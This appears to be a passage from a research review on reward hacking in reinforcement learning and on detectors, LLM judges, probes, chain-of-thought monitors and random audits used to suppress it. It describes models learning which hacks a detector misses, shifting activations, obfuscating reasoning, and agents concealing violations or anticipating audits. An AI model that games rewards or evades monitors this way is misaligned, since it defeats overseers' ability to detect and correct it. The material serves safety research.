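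Regressional failure occurs because a score contains noise. If the true quality of runs and the noise follow independent bell curves with equal variance, half of a high-scoring run's lead over the average is noise. Extremal failure occurs when optimisation produces behaviour outside the range where the proxy was accurate, such as runs unlike any in a detector's reference data. Causal failure comes from rewarding something that merely accompanies the goal. If honest runs tend to be longer, for example, rewarding length will produce longer runs but not more honest ones. Adversarial failure occurs when the policy manipulates the proxy.

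With independent noise of the first kind, true reward keeps rising as the proxy rises, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues saw true reward rise and then fall, which they attributed mainly to extremal failure. They considered their models too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that their curves may not hold for models capable of them.

In the reweighting model, honest work similarly rises from 99 to 99.93 per cent of runs and then declines. The model also accounts for what Gao and colleagues found when they added a KL penalty. The penalty made training settle earlier, much as stopping it early would have done, but did not measurably improve the true reward at a given divergence. In the reweighting model, the penalty determines how far training goes along the same path. However, the model's results resemble theirs only in shape, because they fitted their curves to data on reward models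 and did not test a detector.

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described methods that train a policy directly on preference data. The study used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for the true reward.

More data allows more optimisation, but with quickly diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the divergence budget with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons behind the proxy. Ten times as many comparisons would then allow only 2.3 more nats. Their experiments used up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The delay in the reweighting model is also logarithmic, since each tenfold cut in the miss rate adds the same amount.

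### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty limits the damage in the reweighting model partly because no reward exceeds 1. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines proxies that can occasionally be wrong by an enormous amount. In the paper, the proxy reward is *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value and *X* is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

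"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the initial policy, some policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the initial policy. When the true value is light-tailed, such policies achieve no more of it than the initial policy did.

Raising the probability of a very rare event from *q* to a small value α requires a KL divergence of only about α ln(α/*q*) nats. Suppose the probability that the proxy reward's error exceeds *t* is 1/*t*³, so that errors above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion. Making them occur in 1 per cent of runs adds at least 10 to the average proxy reward and requires about 0.16 nats. Making errors above a million occur in one run in 100,000 also adds at least 10 and requires about 0.0003 nats. If the error were light-tailed, with a probability e^(−*t*) of exceeding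 *t*, either change would require about 10 nats.

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this failure, so the result does not apply to a reward that can only take values such as −1 and 1. The result could still apply if developers added an unbounded score to the reward. Bounding the reward does not stop the slower takeover by hacks the detector misses.

The language reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed. When they searched one of them for high-scoring text, the best sequence they found was so improbable that using it in 1 per cent of responses would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence. Doing so would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They did not search every possible sequence, so rarer and larger errors could exist.

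Light-tailed errors can still be harmful if they depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit when the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper bound. They also describe errors that average zero but occur only when the true value is between −1 and 1. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from those outcomes, so further optimisation cannot raise the average true value above 1.

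One proposed explanation for why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall is that the error depended on the true value. A detector's misses always have this dependence, because it can miss a hack only when the agent has hacked. Every miss therefore rewards a bad outcome.

### Reasons the prediction may fail

The reweighting model assumes that the detector always catches a given hack or always misses it, but a language-model judge might catch a hack in one run and miss it in the next. If it misses a hack with probability *m*, that hack earns 2*m* − 1 on average, which exceeds the honest reward of 0.6 only if *m* is above 0.8. A detector that misses every hack at random 2 per cent of the time gives hacking an average reward of −0.96, and training eliminates it. Training can still favour hacking at the same overall recall of 98 per cent if the detector misses the same hacks every time. A heavier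 penalty helps against hacks that the detector sometimes catches. If flagged hacks earned −9 instead of −1, a hack would need a miss rate above 96 per cent to beat honest work.

Rad and colleagues likewise find that when a checker makes random errors, training still drives out wrong answers as long as the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. The errors only slow the process down. When they added random errors to the scoring of Python problems, accuracy rose or fell in line with this rule. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate, though 44 of the 46 training studies they reviewed used a Qwen model.

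A detector's errors can also change as the agent changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68 per cent of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a stronger model's. That measurement came from outside reinforcement learning, and a change in the agent could also lead the detector to catch hacks it used to miss.

Another objection is that training may never encounter the missed hacks. The multiplication rule cannot create a strategy whose initial share is zero. A strategy with a share of one in 5,000 has an 18 per cent chance of appearing in 1,000 runs and an 86 per cent chance in 10,000, so long training would probably find it. A strategy with a share of one in a billion has a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing in a million runs, but training on other behaviour can make such a rare strategy more likely.

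Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found that models sometimes exploit a checker's fault less as training goes on, even though exploiting it is rewarded. They made an arithmetic checker accept any answer containing a chosen text pattern. When the pattern was common at the start and tended to accompany wrong answers, the model's accuracy collapsed. When such a pattern was rare at the start, it became rarer still, even though it always earned full reward. One possible explanation is that trying to answer correctly soon earned almost as much reward, since the average reward from an accurate checker rose from about 0.2 to 0.9 during training. However, some faults that the model rarely triggered at first also led to collapse.

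Evidence from faults that occur naturally is more reassuring. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short tasks, using an existing test set that averaged only three tests per task. A second version trained on about a hundred different tests per task. Training used no KL penalty. Programs that passed the weak tests but failed the larger set earned reward throughout, and close to half of them were actually wrong. The share of programs that passed only the weak tests did not grow over 400 steps or over 800. On new tasks, the two versions differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

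The untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. These were varied attempts at particular tasks, with no sign of a common trick, so training may have had no single strategy to spread across tasks. Zhang found similar results in two other model families, but limits the claim to small models, short tasks and this length of training. A hack that works on many tasks could spread more easily.

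A penalty might also teach honesty in general. The reweighting model treats each strategy separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for many behaviours, so punishing caught hacks may make missed ones less likely too. Suppose a fraction *g* of what the network learns from caught hacks carries over to missed ones. The effective reward of a missed hack is then (1 − *g*) × 1 + *g* × (−1) = 1 − 2*g*, which falls below the honest reward of 0.6 once *g* exceeds 0.2. If *g* stayed above 0.2, missed hacks would eventually disappear.

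Any effect that penalising caught hacks has in discouraging missed ones may not last, because it depends on the agent continuing to produce hacks that the detector can catch. In the reweighting model, fewer than two runs in 10,000 are caught hacks by *s* = 2.64, which leaves little for the network to learn from. Rewarding missed hacks might also encourage more hacking, since Wang and colleagues review evidence that training on apparently harmless shortcuts can lead models to exploit other evaluators. Measuring which effect is stronger requires training runs with a detector in the reward.

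## Experiments in which the detector's verdict affects training

Researchers have now run many experiments of this kind, mostly with small models and a known loophole. The results range from no hacking to hacking in nearly every run. The most direct evidence comes from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) and from a smaller version of the experiment that the same researchers ran in 2025. Putting a detector in the reward looked fairly safe in the 2025 results but not in the 2026 results.

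### A loophole in a coding environment

Both experiments trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard programming problems. An answer earned 3 points if its code passed the tests and 0.5 for proper formatting. The loophole was that the model's code could replace the function that ran the tests. The prompt included the function's name but no suggestion to replace it. An answer counted as a hack if it passed the model's own version of the tests and failed the real ones.

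In the 2025 experiment, the untrained model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 per cent of its answers. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning without a detector, it hacked about 79 per cent of the time on new problems. In another 14 per cent of answers it replaced the tests even though its solution was correct.

The researchers then added detectors. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, which they had trained on hacks from the same environment. During training it classified only about 80 per cent of answers correctly, yet penalising the answers it flagged kept hacking at 0 per cent in all three runs. They also simulated a detector with 90 per cent accuracy by flipping a random tenth of the true labels. It was more accurate than the probe, but hacking averaged 15 per cent because the rate was high in one of the three runs.

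In runs that ended in hacking, detectors lost about 16 percentage points of accuracy between the start and end of training, while in the other runs their accuracy changed little. The models may have learned to evade the detectors, but there were too few runs for the researchers to tell.

### Penalty and screening

A detector's verdict can affect training through a penalty, which lowers the reward for flagged answers, or through screening, which excludes flagged answers from the update. Both experiments used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The update makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

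Suppose a group of 16 contains four correct answers, eight wrong ones and four hacks, and the detector flags three of the hacks. The average reward is 1.44 if each flagged answer loses 3 points, and 1.65 if screening removes the flagged answers and leaves 13.

| Type of answer | Number | Reward minus average, with penalty | Reward minus average, with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | +2.06 | +1.85 |
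| Wrong | 8 | −0.94 | −1.15 |
| Flagged hack | 3 | −0.94 | Left out |
| Missed hack | 1 | +2.06 | +1.85 |

Whether flagged hacks are penalised or screened out, a missed hack is reinforced as much as a correct answer. The penalty also makes flagged hacks less probable, which may discourage hacking generally, but the model can learn about the detector from the contrast between flagged and missed hacks. Screening prevents the model from learning this way, but training then does nothing to discourage the hacks that were removed.

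In 2025, hacking rose above 20 per cent in four screening runs but only one penalty run. Screening harmed honest learning less than penalties did. At the same detector accuracy, models trained with screening had a solve rate about 2.3 percentage points higher.

Screening can fail even with perfect labels. In the 2025 runs, removing every true hack still left a hacking rate of 0.9 per cent. In the longer 2026 runs, hacking emerged in four runs out of ten. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the definition of a hack, which excludes answers that replace the tests but also solve the problem. Screening keeps these answers and training rewards them, so replacing the tests becomes more common, including on problems the model cannot solve.

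The labels used to train a detector can give it the same gap. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 133,009 coding runs, using either attempted hacks or only successful ones as positive examples. On problems with editable tests, the detectors trained on successful hacks scored an AUROC of only 0.13 to 0.65 at distinguishing attempted hacks from honest work, while those trained on attempts scored 0.96 or more.

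### Ten runs instead of three

The 2026 experiment doubled the length of training to 400 steps and repeated each setting ten times. Wong and colleagues began with two detectors they call naive. One was a probe trained on general examples of deception and flattery, and not on hacks from the environment. The other was a language-model judge, Qwen3 235B, given a general description of reward hacking. The model lost 3 points for each flag, the same number it earned for passing the tests.

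Most runs still ended in hacking. The final models solved slightly more problems than the untrained model when the judge supplied the penalty, and slightly fewer when the probe did. Simulated detectors with 70 and 90 per cent accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real detectors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher.

Some of this failure requires no evasion at all. Let *p* be the share of honest attempts that succeed, *r* the detector's recall, *f* its false-positive rate, and *w* the penalty as a multiple of the reward for passing. Leaving out the formatting reward, which both kinds of answer earn, a hack earns 1 − *wr* on average and an honest attempt earns *p* − *wf*. Honest work therefore pays better only if

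*w*(*r* − *f*) > 1 − *p*.

The model solved about 35 per cent of problems when hacking broke out. With *w* = 1, recall then has to exceed the false-positive rate by more than 65 percentage points. The simulated 90 per cent detector meets this threshold, with a difference of 80 points. The naive probe had a recall of 51 per cent and a false-positive rate of about 10 per cent, a difference of about 41 points. The judge's difference was about 64 points, just below the threshold.

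If the model never solves a problem, *p* is zero. Even with a perfect detector, a hack then scores no worse than an honest failure unless the penalty exceeds the reward for passing.

The inequality does not explain everything. The simulated 70 per cent detector has a difference of 40 points, about the same as the probe, so by this arithmetic hacking should remain equally profitable under both. The two differ in that the simulated detector's errors are random.

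### Errors that a model can learn

An agent can't exploit random misses, but a kind of hack that the detector always misses can become common, as the reweighting model predicts.

In the first three runs by Wong and colleagues, the naive judge's accuracy fell by 43 per cent. The accuracy of three other judges, which had played no part in the training, fell by between 30 and 34 per cent on the same answers. The judges evidently shared weaknesses, which limits the benefit of adding a second judge.

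Wong and colleagues could separate two kinds of probe failure by running the original model on the trained model's answers. If the probe misses a hack even when reading the original model's activations, the error existed before training, but if it misses the hack only when reading the trained model's activations, training has changed them. The model first exploited existing errors, and its activations shifted after hacking had become common. The shift is more worrying because it could also mislead other tools that read the model's activations.

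A detector can get worse at catching hacks even if the model never hacks during training. In one run, Wong and colleagues set the probe's threshold so low that it flagged about 60 per cent of answers at the start. The model never learned to hack, so these flags were false alarms, and training steadily reduced them. By the end, the probe's recall on a separate collection of hacks had fallen from 89 to 48 per cent, which a developer could not have noticed from the model's answers alone.

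Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied lying rather than reward hacking, but their experiment shows most clearly how much the pattern of the detector's errors matters. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on conversations in which it could answer truthfully or lie. A lie detector influenced the labels used to train a reward model. An undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1.

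If the detector missed lies at random, a lie would score 2(1 − *r*) − *r* = 2 − 3*r* points on average, where *r* is recall. This exceeds the 1 point for truth only when recall is below 33 per cent. Under GRPO, however, more than 85 per cent of the model's answers were deceptive once recall fell below about 75 per cent. At 75 per cent recall, lying would have lost points on average if the misses were random. The model did better than that because it learned which lies went undetected.

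Deception fell sharply with higher recall, to 8 per cent of the trained model's answers when the detector caught 95 per cent of lies. The training method also mattered, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) kept deception below 25 per cent at realistic levels of recall. DPO learns from fixed pairs of answers, so the model never tries out its own answers against the reward.

The KL penalty for moving away from an initial, mostly honest model also helped. At about 70 per cent recall, deception fell towards zero as Cundy and Gleave strengthened the penalty, while with a weak penalty about 90 per cent of answers were undetected lies. At about 90 per cent recall, the penalty's strength mattered much less. This result is directly relevant to Pan and colleagues' proposal, because KL divergence from an honest model measures distance from a trusted policy. In this experiment, the penalty worked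 alongside a detector trained on labelled lies.

Cundy and Gleave later worked with Taufeeque and Heimersheim on *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), which used probes to penalise coding models. According to Wong and colleagues, it also found that training against a detector can produce either honesty or concealment. *The Obfuscation Atlas* associated shifts in a model's activations with training that adjusts the model directly through the probe's calculations, but Wong and colleagues found that an ordinary penalty, which gives the model no access to those calculations, is enough to cause such shifts.

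### Closer training data and larger judges

Wong and colleagues next trained a probe on hacks from the environment itself, collected from three unprotected training runs. It had an AUROC of 0.98. When they repeated those three runs with the probe as a penalty, hacking never broke out and the model's activations did not shift. In seven runs with the problems in a different order, the probe still suppressed hacking. But the activations shifted about as much as they had under the naive probe, so a longer run might have ended differently. They tested this probe only on easier problems.

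Larger judges also helped, but their accuracy before training did not predict how much. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B both classified about 85 per cent of answers correctly in the static test. After training with GLM 5.1 as the judge, the model solved 19.4 per cent of problems, compared with 12.7 per cent with Qwen. Letting the judge reason before giving a verdict improved Qwen's accuracy at the end of training but reduced GLM's.

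Stronger and more frequent penalties suppressed hacking better, but with probes they also coincided with larger shifts in activations. When the penalty rose in proportion to the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for passing, 40 per cent of runs collapsed into answers that did not seriously attempt the problem. Screening with a probe eliminated the shift in activations, though hacks that the probe had missed from the start could still spread. Screening with a judge brought no such benefit.

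With no detector, every run on the hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60 per cent of runs on an easy set. Extending the easy runs to 800 steps barely changed the result. The lower rate on easy problems fits the inequality, since a model that solves more problems has less to gain from hacking.

Wong and colleagues then combined lower thresholds and easier problems with either a stronger judge or a screening probe, and tried them on two other tasks:

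- In a medical chat task, the model could earn partial credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. Both detectors brought this behaviour down to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe flagged 48 per cent of acceptable answers in a static test, so the developers would have paid for this in discarded honest work.
- In a biography task, the scoring gave too much weight to detail, and the model learned to invent facts. The improved judge cut hacking by 86 percentage points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. Its recall had been 68 per cent on test data and was about 30 per cent on the hacks that emerged in training.

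### Why the 2025 and 2026 results differ

The choice of probe probably accounts for most of the difference. The 2025 probe was trained on hacks from the environment where it was used, unlike the 2026 naive probe. When Wong and colleagues went back to a probe trained that way, it suppressed hacking again.

The 2025 experiment was also too small to rule out frequent failures. A detector that fails in 40 per cent of runs would still succeed three times in a row 22 per cent of the time. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, three successes in three runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63 per cent.

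Longer training gave rare hacks more time to spread, which may be why screening with perfect labels looked much worse in 2026. Longer training cannot be the whole explanation, because models began to evade the naive probe within the first 200 steps.

The judges also differed. The 2025 judge was only about 50 per cent accurate at identifying hacks during training, but it caught 85 to 95 per cent of them. Penalising what it flagged gave some protection but greatly impaired learning. The 2026 judge wrongly flagged honest work less often but caught only 67 per cent of hacks in the static test.

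### How large the penalty has to be

Jiang and colleagues ran an independent check on an 8-billion-parameter model, using a detector trained on its activations. Their prompt told the model that printing the expected outputs of the example tests counts as success, so the model hacked readily. They subtracted λ times the detector's score, which lies between 0 and 1, from a reward of 1 for passing. In the runs below, the training data included problems with faulty tests that only a hack could pass, but the results come from new problems with correct tests.

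| Penalty weight λ | Hacks among passing answers | Honest passes among all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

A hack with a detector score of 1 earns a reward of 1 − λ, and an honest failure with a score of 0 earns nothing. With a penalty weight λ of 0.5, a hack therefore earns more than an honest failure even when the detector recognises it perfectly. When Jiang and colleagues continued six runs with λ = 1, hacking fell to zero between steps 260 and 360, but with λ = 0.5 it remained common.

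A heavy penalty makes false alarms more harmful. Jiang and colleagues also tested a probe that reads the model's activations after the model is asked whether it answered truthfully. With λ at 10, this probe imposed an average penalty of about 2 on honest answers that passed, twice their reward. The share of empty answers rose from 41 per cent at step 120 to 90 per cent at step 360, while hacking stayed close to zero throughout. A version of the probe trained on more complete labels did not cause this rise, so the first probe's errors were to blame, not heavy penalties as such.

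Another detector, which scored answers by the words they contained, failed in the opposite way. Its AUROC on passing answers fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240, so it usually rated honest answers as more suspicious than hacks. It scored 339 of 344 hacks below 0.5, and hacks again made up 46 per cent of passing answers in training. The activation detector, which was not used in this run's training, still flagged 96 per cent of the hacks. Wong and colleagues' unused judges, by contrast, lost accuracy along with the judge in the reward, so a spare detector is more useful if it works differently from the one the model trains against.

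Jiang and colleagues had more success with activation detectors than Wong and colleagues, but they gave the model far less opportunity to search. Each of their runs sampled eight attempts at each of 120 steps, or 960 in total. Each of the 2026 coding runs sampled 256 answers at each of 400 steps, or 102,400 in total.

### Penalising a model's reasoning

Some detectors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used such a detector during reinforcement learning to penalise reasoning that revealed a plan to hack. According to Cundy and Gleave, the reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the detector. Wong and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that such penalties can fail to suppress the hacking itself. If that happens, developers are worse off than without the penalty, because the hacks continue and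 the evidence of them disappears.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on difficult mathematics problems with a scoring fault that accepted any negative number as correct. The model also earned reward when a detector did not flag its reasoning as suspicious. It learned to avoid being flagged while it kept using the fault.

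Their remedy is a further reward for reasoning that is informative about the answer. For a problem *x*, the model produces *n* pairs of reasoning *z* and output *o*. The reward for pair *i* is based on

ln π(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − ln[(1/*n*) Σₖ π(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ)],

where π gives the model's probability of producing that output after that reasoning. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.4 after its own reasoning and almost zero after the other three pieces of reasoning in a group of four. The average is 0.1, so the expression equals ln 4, or about 1.39. If the answer were equally probable after all four, it would equal zero, since the reasoning would reveal nothing about which answer follows. Anwar and colleagues report that adding this reward prevented the concealment even when the model was training against the detector. It requires no labelled hacks.

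The same approach can partly repair reasoning that has become uninformative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, started with a coding model that had learned to hack while hiding it from a reasoning detector, which caught only 1.4 per cent of its hacks. Further training with a related reward, and a limit on how far the model's outputs could change for given reasoning, raised that share to 37.4 per cent, with a false-positive rate of 3.9 per cent. Rewarding longer reasoning alone raised it to only 3.9 per cent. Most hacks still went undetected, so it is better to keep reasoning informative during training than to try to restore it afterwards.

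### What separated success from failure

In the successful runs, the penalty and the detector's recall were high enough for honest attempts to earn more than hacks. That is necessary but not sufficient, since Cundy and Gleave's model turned to lying at levels of recall where lying at random would have lost points. The detector must also have no weaknesses that the model can find during its training. Strong KL penalties, fixed training data and short runs all reduce the model's ability to find weaknesses, but they also limit what it can learn about the task.

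A detector's overall accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work during training, because it combines recall with false alarms and does not show whether errors are random or repeatable. The hacking rate after training is also an incomplete measure, since it can be zero even if the model has stopped attempting the task or the detector has lost half its recall. Developers would also need to check how well the model performs the task honestly and test the detector on hacks not used in training.

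### Small models and planted loopholes

Apart from Baker and colleagues' work at OpenAI and *The Obfuscation Atlas*, these experiments trained models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. Jiang and colleagues repeated their main result on a 14-billion-parameter model, where the penalty reduced hacks from 95.9 to 4.0 per cent of passing answers. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend across models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. These ranges are too narrow to predict results for much larger models, which may need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses.

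A more serious limitation is that the researchers already knew the loopholes and could label every answer, and the best probes depended on that knowledge. A developer with enough examples of a hack to train such a probe could often close the loophole instead, and Wong and colleagues warn that monitoring is no substitute for careful design of the training environment. When Jiang and colleagues excluded test tampering from a detector's training data, its AUROC on that kind of hack was only 0.76 to 0.82, even before any model had trained against the detector.

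The failures probably generalise better than the successes. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to get past a 235-billion-parameter judge from the reward alone, without writing out its reasoning. A stronger model on a more varied task would have at least as many hacks to choose from, and its developers would know fewer of them in advance.

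## Why retraining the detector or auditing more often may not be enough

A developer whose detector has lost recall can retrain it on the hacks it missed, or audit more runs by having people or a stronger test check them thoroughly. Either measure would work if the agent kept behaving as before, but the agent may adapt to the new detector or the audits.

### What makes retraining unstable

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied predictions that change what they predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default, for example, may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A detector has the same property if agents change their hacks in response to it. Retraining then becomes a loop:

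1. The developers deploy a detector with setting *x*.
2. The agent responds, and the developers collect its new behaviour.
3. They fit the setting that minimises the average loss (a measure of the detector's errors) on that behaviour.
4. They deploy the new detector, and the loop starts again.

A detector is performatively stable if step 3 returns the same setting. Retraining is unstable if the successive detectors never converge to a stable one.

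Suppose the detector estimates the typical length of a hack, in hundreds of lines, and looks for hacks of about that length. The agent responds by writing longer ones. If the current estimate is *x*, the next hacks have length 1 + *e*·*x*, where *e* is the strength of the response. With squared error as the loss, the best new estimate is the length just observed, so

*x*(*t* + 1) = 1 + *e*·*x*(*t*).

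| Round | Estimate when *e* = 0.5 | Estimate when *e* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 5.37 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 26.0 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 187 |

With *e* = 0.5, the detector's error halves every round and the estimate settles at 2. With *e* = 1.2, the error grows by a fifth every round and the estimate grows without limit. The equation still has a fixed point at −5, but retraining moves the estimate away from it unless the estimate starts exactly there. Real hacks can't grow forever, so something would eventually stop the growth, such as the hacks no longer working.

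### The convergence condition

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if *e* < γ/β.

- The sensitivity, *e*, limits how strongly behaviour responds. If the setting changes by a distance *d*, the distribution of behaviour moves by at most *e*·*d*. They measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other.
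- The smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes. A change of one unit in either the setting or the behaviour alters the slope by at most β.
- The strong convexity, γ, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards. Moving a distance *d* from the best setting adds at least γ*d*²/2 to the loss.

If the setting moves by *d*, behaviour moves by at most *e*·*d*, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most β·*e*·*d*. The loss has curvature of at least γ, so the best setting then moves by at most (*e*β/γ)·*d*. If *e*β/γ is below 1, each adjustment is smaller than the last and the settings converge. For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is *e* < 1, as in the table.

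The condition is sufficient but not necessary for retraining to converge. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, states that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any one of the three assumptions fails. Few detectors meet all three. A linear probe can be trained with a strongly convex loss, but a large neural network's loss is generally not convex in its weights.

Thresholds cause a further problem, because a small change in a detector can make an agent switch abruptly from one hack to another. Suppose an agent has two kinds of hack, A and B, and the detector's setting is its estimate of the share that are A. If the estimate is one half or more, the detector searches mainly for A, so the agent uses only B. If the estimate is lower, the agent uses only A. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with this structure, in which retraining moves the setting back and forth between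 0 and 1 forever and no stable point exists.

### Whether capable agents respond more strongly

The convergence condition suggests an argument that retraining will become less reliable as agents improve:

1. An agent changes its hacks when avoiding the detector is worth more than the change costs.
2. The cheaper the change, the further the agent moves.
3. More capable agents can change their hacks more cheaply, because they find working alternatives in fewer attempts.
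4. The detector's loss function, and so γ/β, stays the same.
5. Sensitivity therefore rises with capability and may exceed γ/β.

Perdomo and colleagues' simulation of loan applicants illustrates the second premise. If an applicant gains *x* for each unit of change in their features, and loses *d*²/(2*e*) by changing them by a distance *d*, the best distance is *d* = *e*·*x*. Halving the loss for a given distance doubles *e*, and so doubles the sensitivity.

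The third premise is the least certain. A more capable agent also solves more tasks honestly, which reduces what it can gain from hacking. It also needs information about the detector, from its reward or its own reasoning, before it can respond.

Developers can get around the fourth premise by changing the loss. In the example with *e* = 1.2, adding 0.5*x*² to the squared error penalises large estimates, and retraining settles at about 3.3. But the agent responds to that estimate with hacks of length 5, so the detector is permanently wrong. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect trouble from capable agents, but doesn't show how capable they must be before it starts.

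### Stable detectors that miss hacks

Convergence only means that refitting the detector no longer changes it. If the agent's hacks come to match honest runs on everything the detector measures, retraining cannot improve the detector, which remains stable but flags hacks no more often than honest work.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable detector from an optimal one, which has the lowest loss after the agent has responded to it. They prove that the two are close when sensitivity is low and the loss is well behaved. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable point can be the worst possible setting, even where retraining is guaranteed to converge. This can happen when *e* is between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

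For instance, suppose the detector's setting *x* lies between −1 and 1, the agent's behaviour responds as *z* = 0.75*x*, and the loss is *x*²/2 − *xz*. Retraining sets *x* equal to the latest *z*, which minimises the loss on the data just collected. Each round therefore multiplies *x* by 0.75, and the settings approach zero. But after the agent responds to the new setting, the loss is −*x*²/4, which is highest at zero, so every round of retraining makes the result worse.

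### How audits can improve concealment

An agent can respond to audits by hiding its hacks. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) models an agent that chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and how much effort to put into concealing the unauthorised one. The developer sets the probability of an audit and the size of the sanction, which lowers the agent's payoff if an audit exposes a violation.

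Suppose the sanction is 10 and an audit always exposes an unconcealed violation. Concealment reduces the agent's payoff by 1 and lowers the chance of exposure in an audit to 20 per cent. If *p* is the probability of an audit, the agent's expected loss is 10*p* for an open violation and 1 + 2*p* for a concealed one. Concealment gives the smaller expected loss once *p* exceeds 12.5 per cent.

| Runs audited | Violators conceal? | Gain needed to make a violation worthwhile | Violations caught |
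|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | More than 1 | 10% |
| 30% | Yes | More than 1.6 | 6% |
| 100% | Yes | More than 3 | 20% |

Tripling the audits deters agents that would gain between 1 and 1.6 from a violation, but the developer then catches 6 per cent of the remaining violations, down from 10 per cent. Gans and Holden prove that agents that continue to violate conceal more when auditing is stronger, and identify when the developer catches a smaller share of these agents' violations. Such an agent can also do more harm to others. A developer who sees fewer violations after increasing audits therefore can't tell from the count alone whether the agent is violating less or hiding more.

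### When rare audits are enough

Gans and Holden also show that rare random audits can deter every type of agent in their model if three conditions hold:

- evidence of a violation survives attempts to conceal it;
- the agent cannot learn before acting whether an audit will take place;
- the developer can make the sanction as large as necessary, instead of only withholding the task's reward.

In the example, an agent would gain 3 from a violation. Concealing it reduces the gain to 2 and leaves a 20 per cent chance of exposure if the run is audited. To deter the agent, *p* × 0.2 × sanction must be at least 2, where *p* is the probability of an audit. With a sanction of 10, the developer must audit every run, but with a sanction of 1,000, auditing 1 per cent is enough.

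If the agent could erase all the evidence at a loss of 1, it would gain 2 overall whatever the sanction and however many runs the developer audited, so no audit rate would deter it. More audits help only if the auditor has records that the agent can't easily alter.

Deterrence weakens in a different way if the agent can learn about audits in advance. Suppose it can give up 0.6 units of payoff to find out whether its run will be audited, and then violates only if it won't be. Its average gain is 3(1 − *p*) − 0.6, where *p* is the share of runs audited, and this is positive unless the developer audits at least 80 per cent of runs. A larger sanction does not change that figure because the agent never violates during an audit, so rare audits with severe sanctions are the most vulnerable to this strategy.

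### Audits and penalties in training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested random audits during training in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. They used the coding loophole that Wong and colleagues had studied, and started with a model that hacked in 24 per cent of its training answers. They ran the real tests on about a third of the answers that had passed the weak check. An undetected hack earned 3.5 points, a caught hack −2.5, and an honest failure 0.5.

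When individual answers were audited at random, hacking reached 46 to 56 per cent by the end of training. The sanction was too small for that rate of auditing. With a 33 per cent chance of being caught, a hack earned about 1.5 points on average, still more than an honest failure. A caught hack would have had to earn less than about −5.6 points to remove the advantage.

Raising the penalty has a limited effect in this form of GRPO, because the algorithm divides the difference between each answer's reward and its group's average by the spread of rewards in the group. Li and colleagues prove that in a group of 16, a penalty on one answer pushes the policy away from it by at most 3.75 units, however large the penalty is. Such a penalty also pushes the policy toward each of the other 15 answers by nearly 0.25 units, including any hacks that the audit missed. Gans and Holden's third condition can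 therefore fail during training, even though the developer can set the penalty in the reward to any number.

Choosing which answers to audit worked better than auditing at random. Li and colleagues first checked the groups in which the fewest answers passed, because the algorithm reinforces a hack most strongly when the other answers fail. This brought hacking close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs, with the same penalty as the random methods and about half as many audits. The method still needed a penalty for caught hacks. When they received only the reward for an honest failure, choosing groups this way worked no better than choosing them at random.

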